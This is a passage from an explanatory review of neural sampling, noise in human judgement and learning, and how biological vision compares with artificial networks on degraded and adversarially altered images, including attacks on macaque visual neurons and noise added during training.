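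If V1 encodes the posterior, the likelihood decoder fails only when different likelihoods produce the same posterior in different contexts. For example, the faint stripes in context A give a posterior of 0.8 for "left", and so do stripes in context B that favour "left" by 16 to 1. V1 would respond identically to both, so the decoder could not recover the correct likelihood. Because only these cases contribute, the gap between the two decoders is up to ten times smaller for a posterior code than for a likelihood code, and an experiment needs more data to detect it.

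The priors in the two contexts must differ enough to matter but overlap enough for the same stimuli to occur in both. For low-contrast gratings, Kuo and Walker recommend two bell-curve priors with means about 30 degrees apart and standard deviations of about 20 degrees. Priors with heavier tails work badly because they almost eliminate the coincidences that reveal a posterior code. In simulations with 500 neurons, the measured difference between the decoders approached the calculated gap as trials increased.

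They also applied both decoders to 169 existing recording sessions from mice, in which the stimuli had a single, uniform prior. The theory predicts no difference between the decoders on such data, and the measured difference was indistinguishable from zero. They wrote that nobody had yet run an experiment designed to separate the two hypotheses.

Neurons could pass this test without sampling. In Kuo and Walker's simulations, the posterior sets the average firing rates of the posterior-coding neurons, and the randomness of their spikes is ordinary Poisson noise. The test can show whether expectations reach the early visual cortex in the form that Bayes' theorem requires, but showing that variability represents uncertainty would also require measuring variability.

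### Has anyone changed the variability itself?

None of these recording studies manipulated variability and measured the effect on inference. The researchers changed the stimulus, the task or the animal's experience, or observed changes in brain state, and treated variability as an outcome. Van der Groen and colleagues came closest to such an intervention by applying random currents over the visual cortex, but they tested whether noise helps people detect a weak signal, not whether it changes how uncertain they are.

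A causal test would have to increase the fluctuations in a population of visual neurons without changing its average activity, then measure how certain the animal is. If the fluctuations represent uncertainty, the animal should rely more on its prior, or choose a small, safe reward more often. If they are only noise, its judgements should become more erratic, but its confidence need not fall accordingly.

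The animal would also have to judge the features that the cells sample, because in Shivkumar and colleagues' model, uncertainty about the orientation of a whole pattern does not depend on the variance of those samples.

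## Choices from few samples and noise in learning

The neural sampling hypothesis also predicts how people's answers should vary. If a judgement rests on a few draws from a posterior, a person should answer the same question differently on different occasions, giving each answer roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. Psychologists have found this pattern in tasks that aren't limited by perception, such as guessing how long a cake takes to bake.

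### Answers that look like single draws

*One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) reviews the evidence. In a 2006 experiment, Griffiths and Tenenbaum told people that a cake had been in the oven for 45 minutes and asked for its total baking time. They also asked about poems, films and human life spans. The median answer was close to the median of the correct posterior, calculated from real statistics, but the answers were spread about as widely as the posterior. If everyone had calculated the posterior and reported its median, their answers would have agreed much more closely.

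Category-learning experiments gave a similar result. People learned to sort objects into two groups and then sorted seven more. The share of people who put each object in the first group almost perfectly matched a Bayesian model that averages over every possible sorting rule, but the individual patterns of more than 100 participants did not match it. Each participant seemed to have adopted one or a few rules, and more people adopted the more probable ones.

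Mozer, Pashler and Homaei explained the cake result differently, proposing that each person knows only a few cakes and the crowd looks Bayesian because its members know different ones. Asking the same person twice helps to separate the two accounts. Someone who knows only three baking times should keep drawing on those three, but Vul and colleagues cite experiments in which one person's two guesses became less alike as more time passed between them. However, when they asked people to guess the prices of goods such as diamond rings several times, each person's guesses varied much less than the guesses of different people. This could reflect limited knowledge, or people remembering and reusing their earlier samples.

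### The cost of thinking longer

Suppose that one of two options is right with probability *p*, which is at least 0.5. A perfect reasoner picks that option and is right with probability *p*. Someone who draws a few samples and follows the majority picks it with a smaller probability, *q*, and is right with probability

*qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)

For the mouse that sees a shadow with probability 0.75, one sample gives *q* = 0.75 and an accuracy of 62.5%, against 75% for the perfect reasoner. This gap is the largest possible for a single sample. It shrinks when *p* is close to 0.5, because nobody can do much better than guess, and when *p* is close to 1, because the first sample is nearly always right.

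The table averages over all values of *p* between 0.5 and 1, treated as equally likely. The last column assumes that acting on a decision takes one second and drawing a sample takes a tenth of a second.

| Samples per decision | Average accuracy | Correct decisions per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a guess) | 50% | 30 |
| 1 | 67% | 36 |
| 3 | 70% | 32 |
| 5 | 71% | 29 |
| 11 | 73% | 21 |

Unlimited samples would give 75%, so the first sample provides two-thirds of the possible improvement over guessing. Someone paid for each correct decision earns most by drawing one sample per decision. If each mistake loses as much as a correct decision earns, one sample is still best when acting takes less than about ten times as long as drawing a sample. Vul and colleagues think a ratio near ten is realistic, because a typical trial lasts a few seconds and considering a hypothesis may take a few hundred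 milliseconds, but they call this speculation.

If people economise in this way, they should draw more samples when more is at stake. In experiments on probability matching, one lever might pay out on 70% of trials and another on 30%. The best policy is always to pull the first, but many people pull it only about 70% of the time, as they would if they drew one sample per choice. They then win on 58% of trials instead of 70%. Vul and colleagues compared 25 such experiments and found that people came closer to the best policy when it was worth more money (the correlation was 0.61). But the same correlation would appear if people paid more attention when the money was better.

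The calculation also assumes that no single mistake is disastrous, but a mouse may be eaten if none of its few samples includes the cat. Vul and colleagues suggest people might deliberately oversample high-stakes outcomes. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* develops this idea and treats people's tendency to overestimate the frequency of extreme events as a sensible use of limited time.

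These results only weakly support the idea that visual neurons sample. Vul and colleagues restrict their claim to deliberate judgements, and note that people's decisions in low-level sensory and motor tasks often come much closer to the Bayesian ideal. Each sample they describe is also an exact, independent draw that may take a few hundred milliseconds to produce, whereas V1, if it samples, would produce a new one about every 20 milliseconds.

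### From samples to probabilities

In 2016 Sanborn and Chater argued that a brain could approximate Bayesian inference by sampling alone, without representing any probabilities. When asked for a probability, a person with such a brain could simply report the share of samples in which the event happened, but after one sample that share is always 0 or 1.

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, proposed that people correct for small samples with a prior:

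estimate = (samples containing the event + β) / (all samples + 2β)

β acts like imaginary samples added to the counts for and against an event. Their example is a fairground game in which players throw balls at a coconut on a stick. Someone imagines one throw, which hits the coconut and knocks it off. With β = 1, the estimated probability of a hit is (1 + 1)/(1 + 2) = 2/3. The estimate for "hit and knocked off" is also 2/3, and for "hit but not knocked off" it is 1/3. These last two estimates should add up to 2/3, the probability of a hit, but they add up to 1.

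This incoherence can make estimates more accurate. If the true probability is 0.7, an estimate of 0 or 1 from one sample has a typical error of 0.46, and correcting it to 1/3 or 2/3 reduces that error to 0.20. When the event is nearly certain, the correction increases the error, for example from 0.10 to 0.33 at a true probability of 0.99.

The same formula reproduces some well-known mistakes. One is conservatism, the tendency to avoid estimates near 0 and 1. Ten samples of an event with probability 0.95 give an average estimate of 10.5/12, or about 0.88. Another is the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate "A and B" as more probable than A alone. If A has a probability of 0.1 and the person draws ten samples, the average estimate is 0.17. If "A and B" has a probability of 0.08 but is harder to imagine, so that the person draws only three samples, the average estimate is 0.25.

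An older theory assumes that people count samples without a prior but misread some of them at random. Both theories predict the same averages for simple events and conjunctions, so those averages cannot distinguish them. They differ in how much they predict a person's repeated estimates will vary. According to *SAMPLING*, the web page of a University of Warwick research project run by Sanborn's group, the variation fits a small number of samples adjusted by a prior. Zhu and colleagues were more cautious in 2020, finding that which theory better fit individual responses depended on the number of samples they assumed.

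### Confidence from few samples

A sampler can also report confidence as the share of samples that agree with its answer. The table shows the results, assuming again that *p* is equally likely to take any value between 0.5 and 1, and that the person's posterior is correct.

| Samples for and against the answer | Share of samples that agree | How often the answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 100% | 67% |
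| 2 and 1 | 67% | 60% |
| 3 and 0 | 100% | 80% |
| 4 and 1 | 80% | 71% |
| 5 and 0 | 100% | 86% |

The raw share overstates accuracy in every row. Adding one imaginary sample to each side makes confidence equal to the last column, so the Bayesian sampler is perfectly calibrated here, even with a single sample, but only because β = 1 happens to match the mixture of easy and hard questions. A person who draws one sample always reports 67% confidence, but is right 50.5% of the time if every question is hard (*p* = 0.55) and 90.5% of the time if every question is easy (*p* = 0.95). Psychologists have often found overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones, although some of that pattern comes from how they choose and score the questions.

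Using few samples harms estimates of ranges more than estimates of single probabilities. Suppose someone must give a range with a 90% chance of containing the true baking time, and answers with the shortest and longest of three imagined times. If the true time comes from the same distribution as the samples, it is equally likely to be the lowest, second, third or highest of the four numbers, so the range contains it only half the time. A range from five samples contains it 67% of the time, and reaching 90% takes 19 samples.

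So behaviour can come from sampling a correct posterior and still be badly calibrated, though more samples reduce the error. The Warwick group compared novice, occasional and expert poker players and found that people whose probability judgements were more coherent were also more accurate, as expected if the more coherent people drew more samples. But drawing more samples does not correct a wrong posterior.

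### Samples that depend on one another

The calculations so far assume independent samples. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, in which each sample is a small change to the last. The model keeps sampling until the samples favour one answer strongly enough, which determines the response time. It calculates confidence from the balance of samples between the answers, plus a prior count.

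Ambiguous figures show why dependence between samples matters. Suppose the two readings of a Necker cube each have a probability of 49%, and a compromise between them has 2%. Independent samples would change reading about every second draw, and the cube would flicker. A local sampler has to pass through the compromise to switch readings. It proposes that move on half of its steps and accepts it with probability 0.02/0.49, about 4%, so it leaves a reading once in 49 steps on average. From the compromise it is equally likely to go back or go on, so it switches readings about every 100 steps, or every two seconds at 20 milliseconds a step.

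Gershman, Vul and Tenenbaum proposed a sampling account of ambiguous figures in 2012. Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Noise in Cognition*, use these figures to argue that noise helps thought, because a search that only moves to more probable interpretations gets stuck on the first one it reaches. They favour an algorithm that runs several chains at once, some of them on a flattened version of the distribution where crossing between peaks is easy. When a chain on the flattened version swaps places with the main chain, the sampler makes a large jump.

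This algorithm reproduces two patterns in people's errors. In one experiment, people tried to press a key every three seconds, 1,000 times in a row. Most intervals differed little from the one before, but a few differed far more than bell-curve noise would produce, and slow drifts linked intervals many presses apart. The algorithm's largest jumps may still be too small, though, unless the distribution it samples has extreme values of its own.

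Recent tests have had mixed results. Sanborn and others extended the model to choices between options that people value differently. Its predictions matched people's choices well, but less well than the leading explanations did. Two 2026 studies asked people to say what came to mind. Spicer, Li and colleagues found that the outcomes people generated in risky choices were biased and depended on the previous ones. Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues concluded that people who try to produce random items give those that come to mind in natural settings. Both results fit a local sampler, but biased and dependent samples are less useful than the exact ones that Vul and colleagues assumed. People might also sample when asked for examples but choose in some other way.

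### Noise in updating what one has learned

Experiments on learning from rewards offer a different view of noisy behaviour. In a typical one, a person chooses repeatedly between two slot machines whose payoffs drift over time. The standard model estimates the value of each machine and, after every payoff, moves that machine's estimate part of the way towards the payoff. People often choose the machine with the lower estimate. Researchers usually attributed this to exploration, or trying the other machine in case it has improved.

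In 2019 Findling, Wyart and others proposed that the updating of learned values is itself imprecise. Suppose a person values one machine at 60 and the other at 50, and the second pays 80. Moving 40% of the way to the new payoff raises its value by 12, to 62, so the person should now prefer it. If the update has random error with a standard deviation of 3, a quarter of its size, the value ends up below 60 about one time in four. The person then picks the first machine because it seems better, but an outside observer would call the choice random or exploratory.

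The two explanations can be told apart because a random choice affects one trial, whereas an error in an estimate stays in memory and biases later choices. The researchers fitted both explanations to people's behaviour and attributed more than half of the choices that went against the model's best estimate to noisy learning. Activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, and changes in pupil size predicted the size of the learning errors from trial to trial.

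Variability in choice and noise in learning can change in opposite directions. In *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* (2023), people whose rewards changed more unpredictably chose more variably but learned more precisely. Some of the variability may therefore be useful exploration that people adjust to circumstances.

### Lapses, exploration or a wrong model

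Inattention and mistaken key presses explain some inconsistency, but probably not much. When people choose twice between the same two gambles of similar value, they reverse themselves about 25% of the time. Sanborn and colleagues report that inconsistency falls to between 2% and 5% when one gamble is plainly better. Random key-press errors would be equally common in both cases.

Exploration is harder to rule out. Most models of reward learning contain one number for how randomly a person chooses. *Expecting the unexpected*, a review of learning from childhood onwards, notes that researchers can interpret this number as exploration or as noise, and sometimes cannot tell which is right. A cleaner design shows people the payoffs of both machines after every choice, so that exploring gives them no extra information.

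The most serious rival explanation is that people follow a consistent rule that is missing from the experimenter's model. The best learning rate is higher when payoffs really change and lower when they only fluctuate around a fixed average. In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* (2025), people correctly learned faster when payoffs changed more. Fluctuation had no overall effect on their learning rate, and when payoffs changed little, more fluctuation wrongly made them learn faster. People may be reasoning sensibly from a poor estimate of which kind of uncertainty they face.

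If a model assumes the wrong learning rule, its errors can look like noise that grows with the size of the update. *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning* (2025) found that the learning rate varies with how surprising the payoff is. Suppose a person's estimate moves 30% of the way to the payoff after a surprise of 10 points and 50% after a surprise of 40, so the updates are 3 and 20. A model with a fixed rate of 40% predicts updates of 4 and 16. It would treat the differences, −1 and +4, as random errors that are larger for larger updates, although the person made no random errors.

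Repeating the same trials exactly can separate random variation from consistent biases, since a consistent rule gives the same answer each time. Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues did this in 2016 with a task where people combined several visual cues. They attributed about two-thirds of the departures from ideal inference to random variation and the rest to consistent biases. Findling and Wyart attributed around 30% of the learning noise they found to consistent biases.

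### Networks that compute with noise

None of this shows that imprecise learning is useful. Findling and Wyart (2024) tested that in *Computation noise promotes zero-shot adaptation to uncertainty during decision-making*. They trained recurrent networks of 48 units with and without random noise added to every unit at every step, then froze the weights and changed the task.

In the first task, each of eight symbols predicted, with varying reliability, which of two actions would bring a reward. Each training trial showed one symbol five times. Each test trial showed a mixed sequence of up to 16 symbols, with repeats allowed, and the network had to combine them. The noise-free networks had learned the training task perfectly, but in the test they used only the first symbol. The best noisy networks scored 87.3%, close to the 91.9% of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. They gave more weight to more reliable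 symbols, although they had not been trained to combine symbols.

The training task explains the difference. Without noise, the first of five identical symbols contains everything a network needs, so using the other four doesn't improve its performance. With noise, a network that averages over all five cuts its random error by more than half (a factor of √5). Learning to average also prepares it to combine different symbols.

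The second task used two slot machines that paid out with probabilities of 95% and 5%. In training, the better machine stayed the same throughout a game. When Findling and Wyart swapped the machines halfway through a test game, the noisy networks soon switched to the other machine. The noise-free networks mostly kept choosing the original one, even though their internal activity reflected the missing rewards.

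In both tasks, switching off the noise in the units after training made the noisy networks adapt less well. In contrast, switching off dropout (a common training method that randomly silences units) or input noise improved performance on the symbol test. So the noise in the units affected adaptation during the test as well as during training. Eckstein and Srinivasan have shown that a network can depend on its training noise merely because it has learned to compensate for it, but here the noisy networks also outperformed networks that never had noise.

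The advantage disappeared when Findling and Wyart trained both kinds of network on slot machines that swapped payoffs every 25 trials. Both then did about equally well and learned faster when the payoffs were changing, and the noisy networks improved when the noise was switched off. Noise had therefore substituted for training on changing payoffs, and a designer who can provide that training does not need noise. Noise still benefits an animal, which cannot experience every kind of change in advance, but other mechanisms can provide the same benefit. Findling and Wyart cite networks with adjustable memory gates that, after training at one rate of change, adapt to other rates without noise.

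The networks performed best at a moderate noise level, so Findling and Wyart looked for the same pattern in data from 198 volunteers, who played two blocks of 72 trials online with drifting payoffs. Those with the least learning noise won fewer points than those with a moderate amount, whereas a standard learning model with added noise predicts that less noise is always better. The result is a correlation, and the researchers estimated each person's noise from the same choices that determined the score. People with very low estimates might also differ in other ways, such as learning too slowly to keep up with the payoffs.

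## How robust biological vision is

The argument from brains to machines assumes that biological perception is robust. Robustness to random corruption is easy to test, because experimenters can show people and networks the same degraded pictures. Deliberate attacks are much harder to test, because an attacker builds an adversarial example from detailed knowledge of how a system responds to each pixel, and nobody has that knowledge of a brain.

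### Degraded pictures

In experiments from 2018 and 2019, people were far better than networks at recognising degraded pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found in *LAION-C* that this lead had mostly gone. Part of the change comes from training data. The older networks learned from ImageNet, a curated collection of mostly clean photographs. Newer ones learn from hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, many of them blurred, noisy or badly compressed, so little in the standard corruption tests is still unfamiliar to them.

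Li and colleagues therefore devised six distortions that rarely occur on the web. They rebuilt photographs as mosaics of small unrelated pictures, broke them into bent vertical lines, shifted strips of them sideways, covered them with stickers or geometric shapes, and changed the brightness of alternate squares. Nineteen people in a dark laboratory looked at each picture for 2.5 seconds and chose one of 16 categories, completing 11,400 trials in all. Li and colleagues gave the same task to 58 vision models.

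On the mosaics, vertical lines and shifted strips, the best person and the best model did about equally well, though people did better on the strongest version of the vertical lines. On the other three distortions, the best model did much better. Experience with the distortions also mattered. When Li and colleagues trained one large network on them, its accuracy rose from 45% to 81% on the mosaics and from 25% to 67% on the pictures with stickers.

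People still outperform neural networks in some conditions. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, ranked 65 kinds and strengths of distortion by how hard people found them, using an older set of human data with four people per condition. Networks usually beat people on pictures that people found about as easy as clean ones, but people often still did better when strong blurring had removed the fine detail.

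Equal accuracy does not mean that people and networks recognise things in the same way. Error consistency measures whether two observers go wrong on the same pictures:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a person and a network are each right on 80% of pictures. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pictures. If they do so on 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Li and colleagues found κ values between 0 and 0.4 for people and networks, the same range as for older, much less accurate networks. Xu and colleagues found that no network came close to the agreement between one person and another.

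These scores call for some caution. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) found that the uncertainty for a single type of corruption can be large, and that a big difference in accuracy between two observers limits how high κ can be. If a person is right 60% of the time and a network is right 95% of the time, κ cannot exceed 0.15. Even so, the best networks seem to have caught up with people on corrupted pictures by using different visual cues.

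### Attacking a monkey's visual cortex

To attack a network, an engineer calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the output, moves every pixel in the harmful direction, and repeats. Neuroscientists cannot do this to a biological neuron. If they try random changes instead, they will almost certainly miss the worst one, because the effects of random changes mostly cancel, as they did across the toy classifier's 10,000 pixels.

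Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, got round this by attacking a model of the neurons. They recorded from 21 sites in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the visual pathway that supports object recognition. A site is the tip of an electrode, which may pick up several neurons. On each of six days they went through the same steps:

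1. They used an artificial network that imitated the 21 sites to design small changes to photographs, each meant to raise or lower one site's response as much as possible.
2. They showed the monkey the original and altered photographs in shuffled order for 100 milliseconds each, and counted the spikes.
3. They retrained the network on the new recordings, so that the next day's attacks would work better.

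They measured the size of a change to an image by squaring the change in each colour value, adding up the squares and taking the square root, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of size 1.73. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so a change of size 1 spread evenly over them alters each by less than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

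Guo and colleagues compared neurons with artificial units by dividing the average change in each IT site's response under attack by the standard deviation of its responses to different clean photographs. They did the same for units near the output of ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network. Attacks changed the ResNet50 units' responses by more than ten times their normal variation across photographs, while the IT sites were about ten times less sensitive.

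In adversarial training, engineers attack a network throughout its training and teach it to answer correctly anyway. Surprisingly, units in two networks trained this way were slightly less sensitive than the monkey's neurons.

Each site responded strongly to some of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and weakly to others, but the attacks could also override these preferences. Changes of about 2.5 to 4 were typically enough to make a picture from a site's least preferred category, such as a dog, evoke as strong a response as pictures from its most preferred category. At size 10, the altered pictures drove 17 sites to an average of about 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for their most preferred categories. The altered pictures usually did not look like the preferred category.

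All these figures are lower bounds on the neurons' sensitivity. Guo and colleagues knew every connection of the artificial units and kept the most effective of 100 attacks on each, but they had only an approximate model of each neuron, and a better model might have let them find a more damaging change. As the model improved between the second and sixth days, the effect of a size-1 attack grew 2.7-fold. They also counted a change in response as positive only when it went in the direction the model had predicted, which avoids mistaking random scatter for sensitivity but understates the effect whenever the predicted direction was wrong. So the monkey's tenfold advantage over the standard network could be smaller than it looks, and its slight disadvantage against the adversarially trained ones could be larger.

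### What trial-to-trial noise does to an attack

Guo and colleagues scaled each response by its variation across photographs, which leaves out variation from trial to trial. That trial-to-trial variation makes a shift in a neuron's response harder to detect. An artificial unit gives the same output every time, so the next layer receives any shift without noise.

Suppose a site fires 10 spikes on average in the counting window, and this average has a standard deviation of 4 across photographs. An attack that raises the average by one standard deviation brings it to 14. With a Fano factor of 1.2, the spike count has a variance of 12 across repeats of one photograph, or a standard deviation of about 3.5. On a single presentation, the attack's shift of 4 spikes is barely larger than this random variation.

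This does not mean that the noise protects the animal. A shift of 4 spikes is about as large as the difference between two ordinary photographs, so scatter that hid the attack from a later brain area would hide that difference too. Later areas also combine signals from many neurons. If an attack raised 100 such sites by 4 spikes each, and their scatter were independent, the average would rise by 4 with a scatter of only 0.35, making the attack obvious. If it raised only one of the 100, the average would rise by 0.04 and the scatter would hide the attack. Whether noise hides an attack therefore depends on how many neurons the attack can shift together, but Guo and colleagues attacked one site at a time.

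In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) extended the attacks to small groups. In three macaques, they designed nearly imperceptible image changes that pushed about ten IT sites towards a pattern of activity chosen in advance. The population typically moved 2.7 standard deviations in the intended direction, about two and a half times as far as in unintended ones. Ten sites are a tiny sample of IT, but the result makes it less likely that attacks work only on isolated neurons.

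Guo and colleagues had to explain why primate vision seems robust although its neurons are not. Primate behaviour may be less robust than people assume. Alternatively, the whole IT population, or an area that receives its signals, may correct the errors of individual neurons. Their online experiment suggests that such correction happens. Fifty people judged whether two briefly shown pictures were identical, and they detected size-1 changes designed for the monkey's neurons only 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But they were looking for any difference between the pictures, and nobody had designed the changes to fool them.

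### Fooling people

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) made the first well-known attempt to fool people with adversarial images, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They designed attacks against ten networks at once, after adding a first stage that blurs the image toward its edges, as the eye does. They then showed the pictures to 38 people for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns that cut short further processing. People made more mistakes on the attacked pictures than on clean ones.

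Any added pattern might have this effect by making a picture harder to see, so Elsayed and colleagues also tried adding each pattern upside down. The flipped patterns did less harm, although the difference was only marginal for pictures of spiders and snakes. In another test, neither available answer was right. For example, people might see an aeroplane altered to look like a dog to the networks, and have to answer "cat" or "dog". They chose the attack's target more often than chance.

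The changes were large. Each colour value could shift by up to 32 of its 255 steps in the main test, and by up to 40 when neither answer was right. Guo and colleagues put a change of 32 steps at 48.7 on their scale, and note that above about 20 an attacker can fool people just by pasting in a picture of something else. People with unlimited time to look at the altered pictures generally still named the original object.

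Other studies tested whether people see in adversarial images what networks see. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could often predict a machine's label, even for patterns resembling television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that the agreement was weak and seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as colour. The agreement fell nearly to chance once the experimenters controlled for factors such as which answers people could choose from.

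*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) used a more sensitive test with much smaller changes. People saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side, for as long as they liked. For example, neither version showed a cat, but the attack had pushed one towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". When asked which was more cat-like, people chose the version pushed towards "cat" slightly more often than chance. When asked which was more truck-like, they tended to choose the other one, so they were not just picking the more distorted picture.

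The bias was reliable even when no colour value changed by more than 2 of the 255 steps, but it was tiny. People made the choice the attack intended on 52% of trials, while a network that the attackers had not used to design the changes did so on 85.3%. When people named a single picture, they made few errors even with changes of 16 steps.

The gap between 52% and 85.3% probably overstates the difference in sensitivity. A noiseless system with a slight preference for one picture chooses it every time. A person with an equally strong preference, but whose judgement fluctuates by much more than that preference, chooses it barely more than half the time. Noise here weakens the attack on any single decision but leaves the average bias in place, and Veerabadran and colleagues point out that a small bias could matter across a large population.

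Better-designed image changes affect people's answers much more. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used adversarially trained networks to design the changes. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine animal categories. With changes of size 30, about 90% of their answers no longer matched the original picture. When the changes were designed to make people choose a particular category, they chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes of the same size designed with a standard network had almost no effect. Changes typically had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as they disrupted an adversarially trained network.

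Probably not all of these count as mistakes. A change of size 30, spread evenly, alters each colour value by about 20 steps, and the altered dog may contain real cat features that anyone can see. Elsayed and colleagues required an adversarial change to be too small to alter what the picture shows, so a person who answers "cat" to a picture that has become cat-like is arguably right. The experiment still establishes that human perception can change sharply within a range where researchers had thought it was stable because random changes of the same size do little.

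### Robust networks that do not see as people do

Adversarial training may make a network's units about as steady as IT neurons. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether it also makes the network categorise pictures as people do. They searched the output of an image generator for pictures on which two robust networks confidently disagreed, with one answering, say, lion and the other race car. They found 1,008 such pictures, involving four networks, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers.

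People agreed with each network on between 48.6% and 51.3% of its own pictures. The average of the four had to be 50%, because a person who disagreed with one network in a pair agreed with the other, but people could have sided with one network nearly every time. In simulations where people's choices followed one network's preferences, they agreed with that network between 85% and 88% of the time, about as often as a real person's answer matched the majority view of other participants. None of the four networks came near this, even on the pictures everyone agreed on.

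These pictures were the hardest possible test for the four networks, so Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust networks that had played no part in making the pictures. On average, these networks agreed with a given person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed 81.3% of the time. More robust networks did not agree with people any better. Adversarial training constrains a network's answers only close to ordinary photographs, so it does not determine where the boundary between lions and race cars should lie further away.

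Recordings from monkeys give similar results. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2026), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, used the activity of neurons in V4 and IT, or of units in a network, to estimate how strongly each image was classified as, for example, a car rather than a boat. They then correlated these values across images. The correlation between two monkeys was 0.57. Between monkeys and standard networks it averaged 0.29, and between monkeys and adversarially trained networks 0.27. By contrast, Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, found that robust networks were often better at predicting how V4 neurons respond to unfamiliar artificial patterns, although a network's degree of robustness did not predict how well it did this.

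Guo and colleagues found neurons and robust units about equally sensitive, but two systems can be equally sensitive and still rely on different features, and perhaps on different mechanisms.

### Rival explanations

Noise is only one possible source of whatever robustness biological vision has. The eye also filters out some attacks, because its resolution is high only near the centre of gaze. A change too fine for peripheral vision to detect has no effect there.

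V1 may discard more fine detail than artificial networks do. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (Kong, Margalit and colleagues, 2022) reports that few macaque V1 cells prefer very fine detail, whereas many units in artificial networks do. The researchers also split each system's responses into independent patterns of activity and ranked these by variance. If the variance of the *n*th pattern falls as 1/*n*^α, the 100th pattern has a hundredth of the first pattern's variance when α = 1, and a tenth when α = 0.5. Earlier theoretical work implies that when α is below 1, tiny changes to an image can cause very large changes in the responses. The measured α was close to 1 for 166 macaque neurons and much lower for the networks. Adversarial training raised the networks' α only slightly, so a high α cannot be the only way to become robust.

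Eye movements may help too, because they keep changing the image on the retina. In modelling work for their 2025 experiments, Gaziv and colleagues found no single pattern that would push IT in a chosen direction whichever photograph it was added to, so the attack had to be designed for each image. But when they designed a separate change for each of eight views of a scene, shown for about 180 milliseconds each to imitate glances, the attack still worked. Eye movements would therefore protect an animal mainly against an attacker who does not know where it is looking.

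Another possible explanation is recurrence, the feedback between and within brain areas that most of these networks lack. Elsayed and colleagues thought it might explain why their attacks worked only on brief glimpses. They also acknowledged that people with unlimited time might be just as easy to fool, but with attacks that can't be found using networks without feedback. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found that viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to their attacks, which is some evidence against recurrence. But they didn't show a masking pattern after each picture, so the brain could keep processing even the briefest ones.

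Experience may also help make human vision robust. People learn from continuous, moving, three-dimensional scenes that they can also touch and hear, and they use vision for many purposes besides naming objects. Veerabadran and colleagues cite experiments in which networks became more resistant to attack when they had more training data, several tasks to learn, explicit information about depth and objects, or recurrent connections, but they do not list noise as a factor.

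None of these researchers varied the noise in a brain and measured the effect on robustness, so they cannot say how much noise contributes. Engineers can switch noise on and off in networks with a noisy first stage modelled on V1, but a benefit there would not show that monkeys get the same benefit.

The networks that match people on distorted pictures, and the adversarially trained networks whose units are slightly steadier than IT neurons, normally use no randomness once they are trained. Noise is therefore not necessary for either kind of robustness. But engineers get the steadier units by attacking a network throughout its training, which presumably doesn't happen to a growing monkey. The monkey's brain must become robust in some other way, and noise could contribute.

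## Noise added during training and brain-like noisy layers

If noise helps make a monkey's brain robust, it may do so by pushing the visual system, as it learns, towards features that small changes cannot disturb. Engineers can test a version of this idea by training artificial networks with noise. The simplest method, which is older than deep learning, is to add fresh random numbers to the pixels each time the network sees a training image, so that it cannot fit any one image too exactly.

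### Training noise as a penalty on slopes

*Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) shows how small noise added during training affects the trained network. The argument is easiest to follow in a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to give an output *y*. Training minimizes the average squared error (*y* − *t*)², where *t* is the right answer.

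Now add to each pixel an independent random number with mean 0 and variance *s*². The output changes by the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by its pixel's weight. That change averages 0 and has a variance of *s*²(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + …), so

average squared error with noise = squared error without noise + *s*²(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + …)

For a linear model the formula is exact, however large the noise. Statisticians call its right-hand side ridge regression, a standard method that penalizes large weights. If the pixels vary independently across the training images, the penalty multiplies each weight by *v*/(*v* + *s*²), where *v* is the pixel's variance. With *s* = 0.1, a pixel with a variance of 1 keeps 99% of its weight, and one with a variance of 0.0001 keeps about 1%. The noise makes the model mostly ignore pixels that vary little, whose signals a small change to the image could easily reverse.

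A deep network's output is not a straight-line function of its input, so Bishop approximated it near each image by a slope and a curvature for each pixel. Let *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on be the slopes, meaning how fast the output changes as each pixel changes, and let *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on be the curvatures, meaning how fast the slopes themselves change. Terms that multiply the noise in two different pixels average to zero, which leaves

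average squared error with noise ≈ (*y* − *t*)² + *s*²(*g*₁² + *g*₂² + …) + *s*²(*y* − *t*)(*c*₁ + *c*₂ + …)

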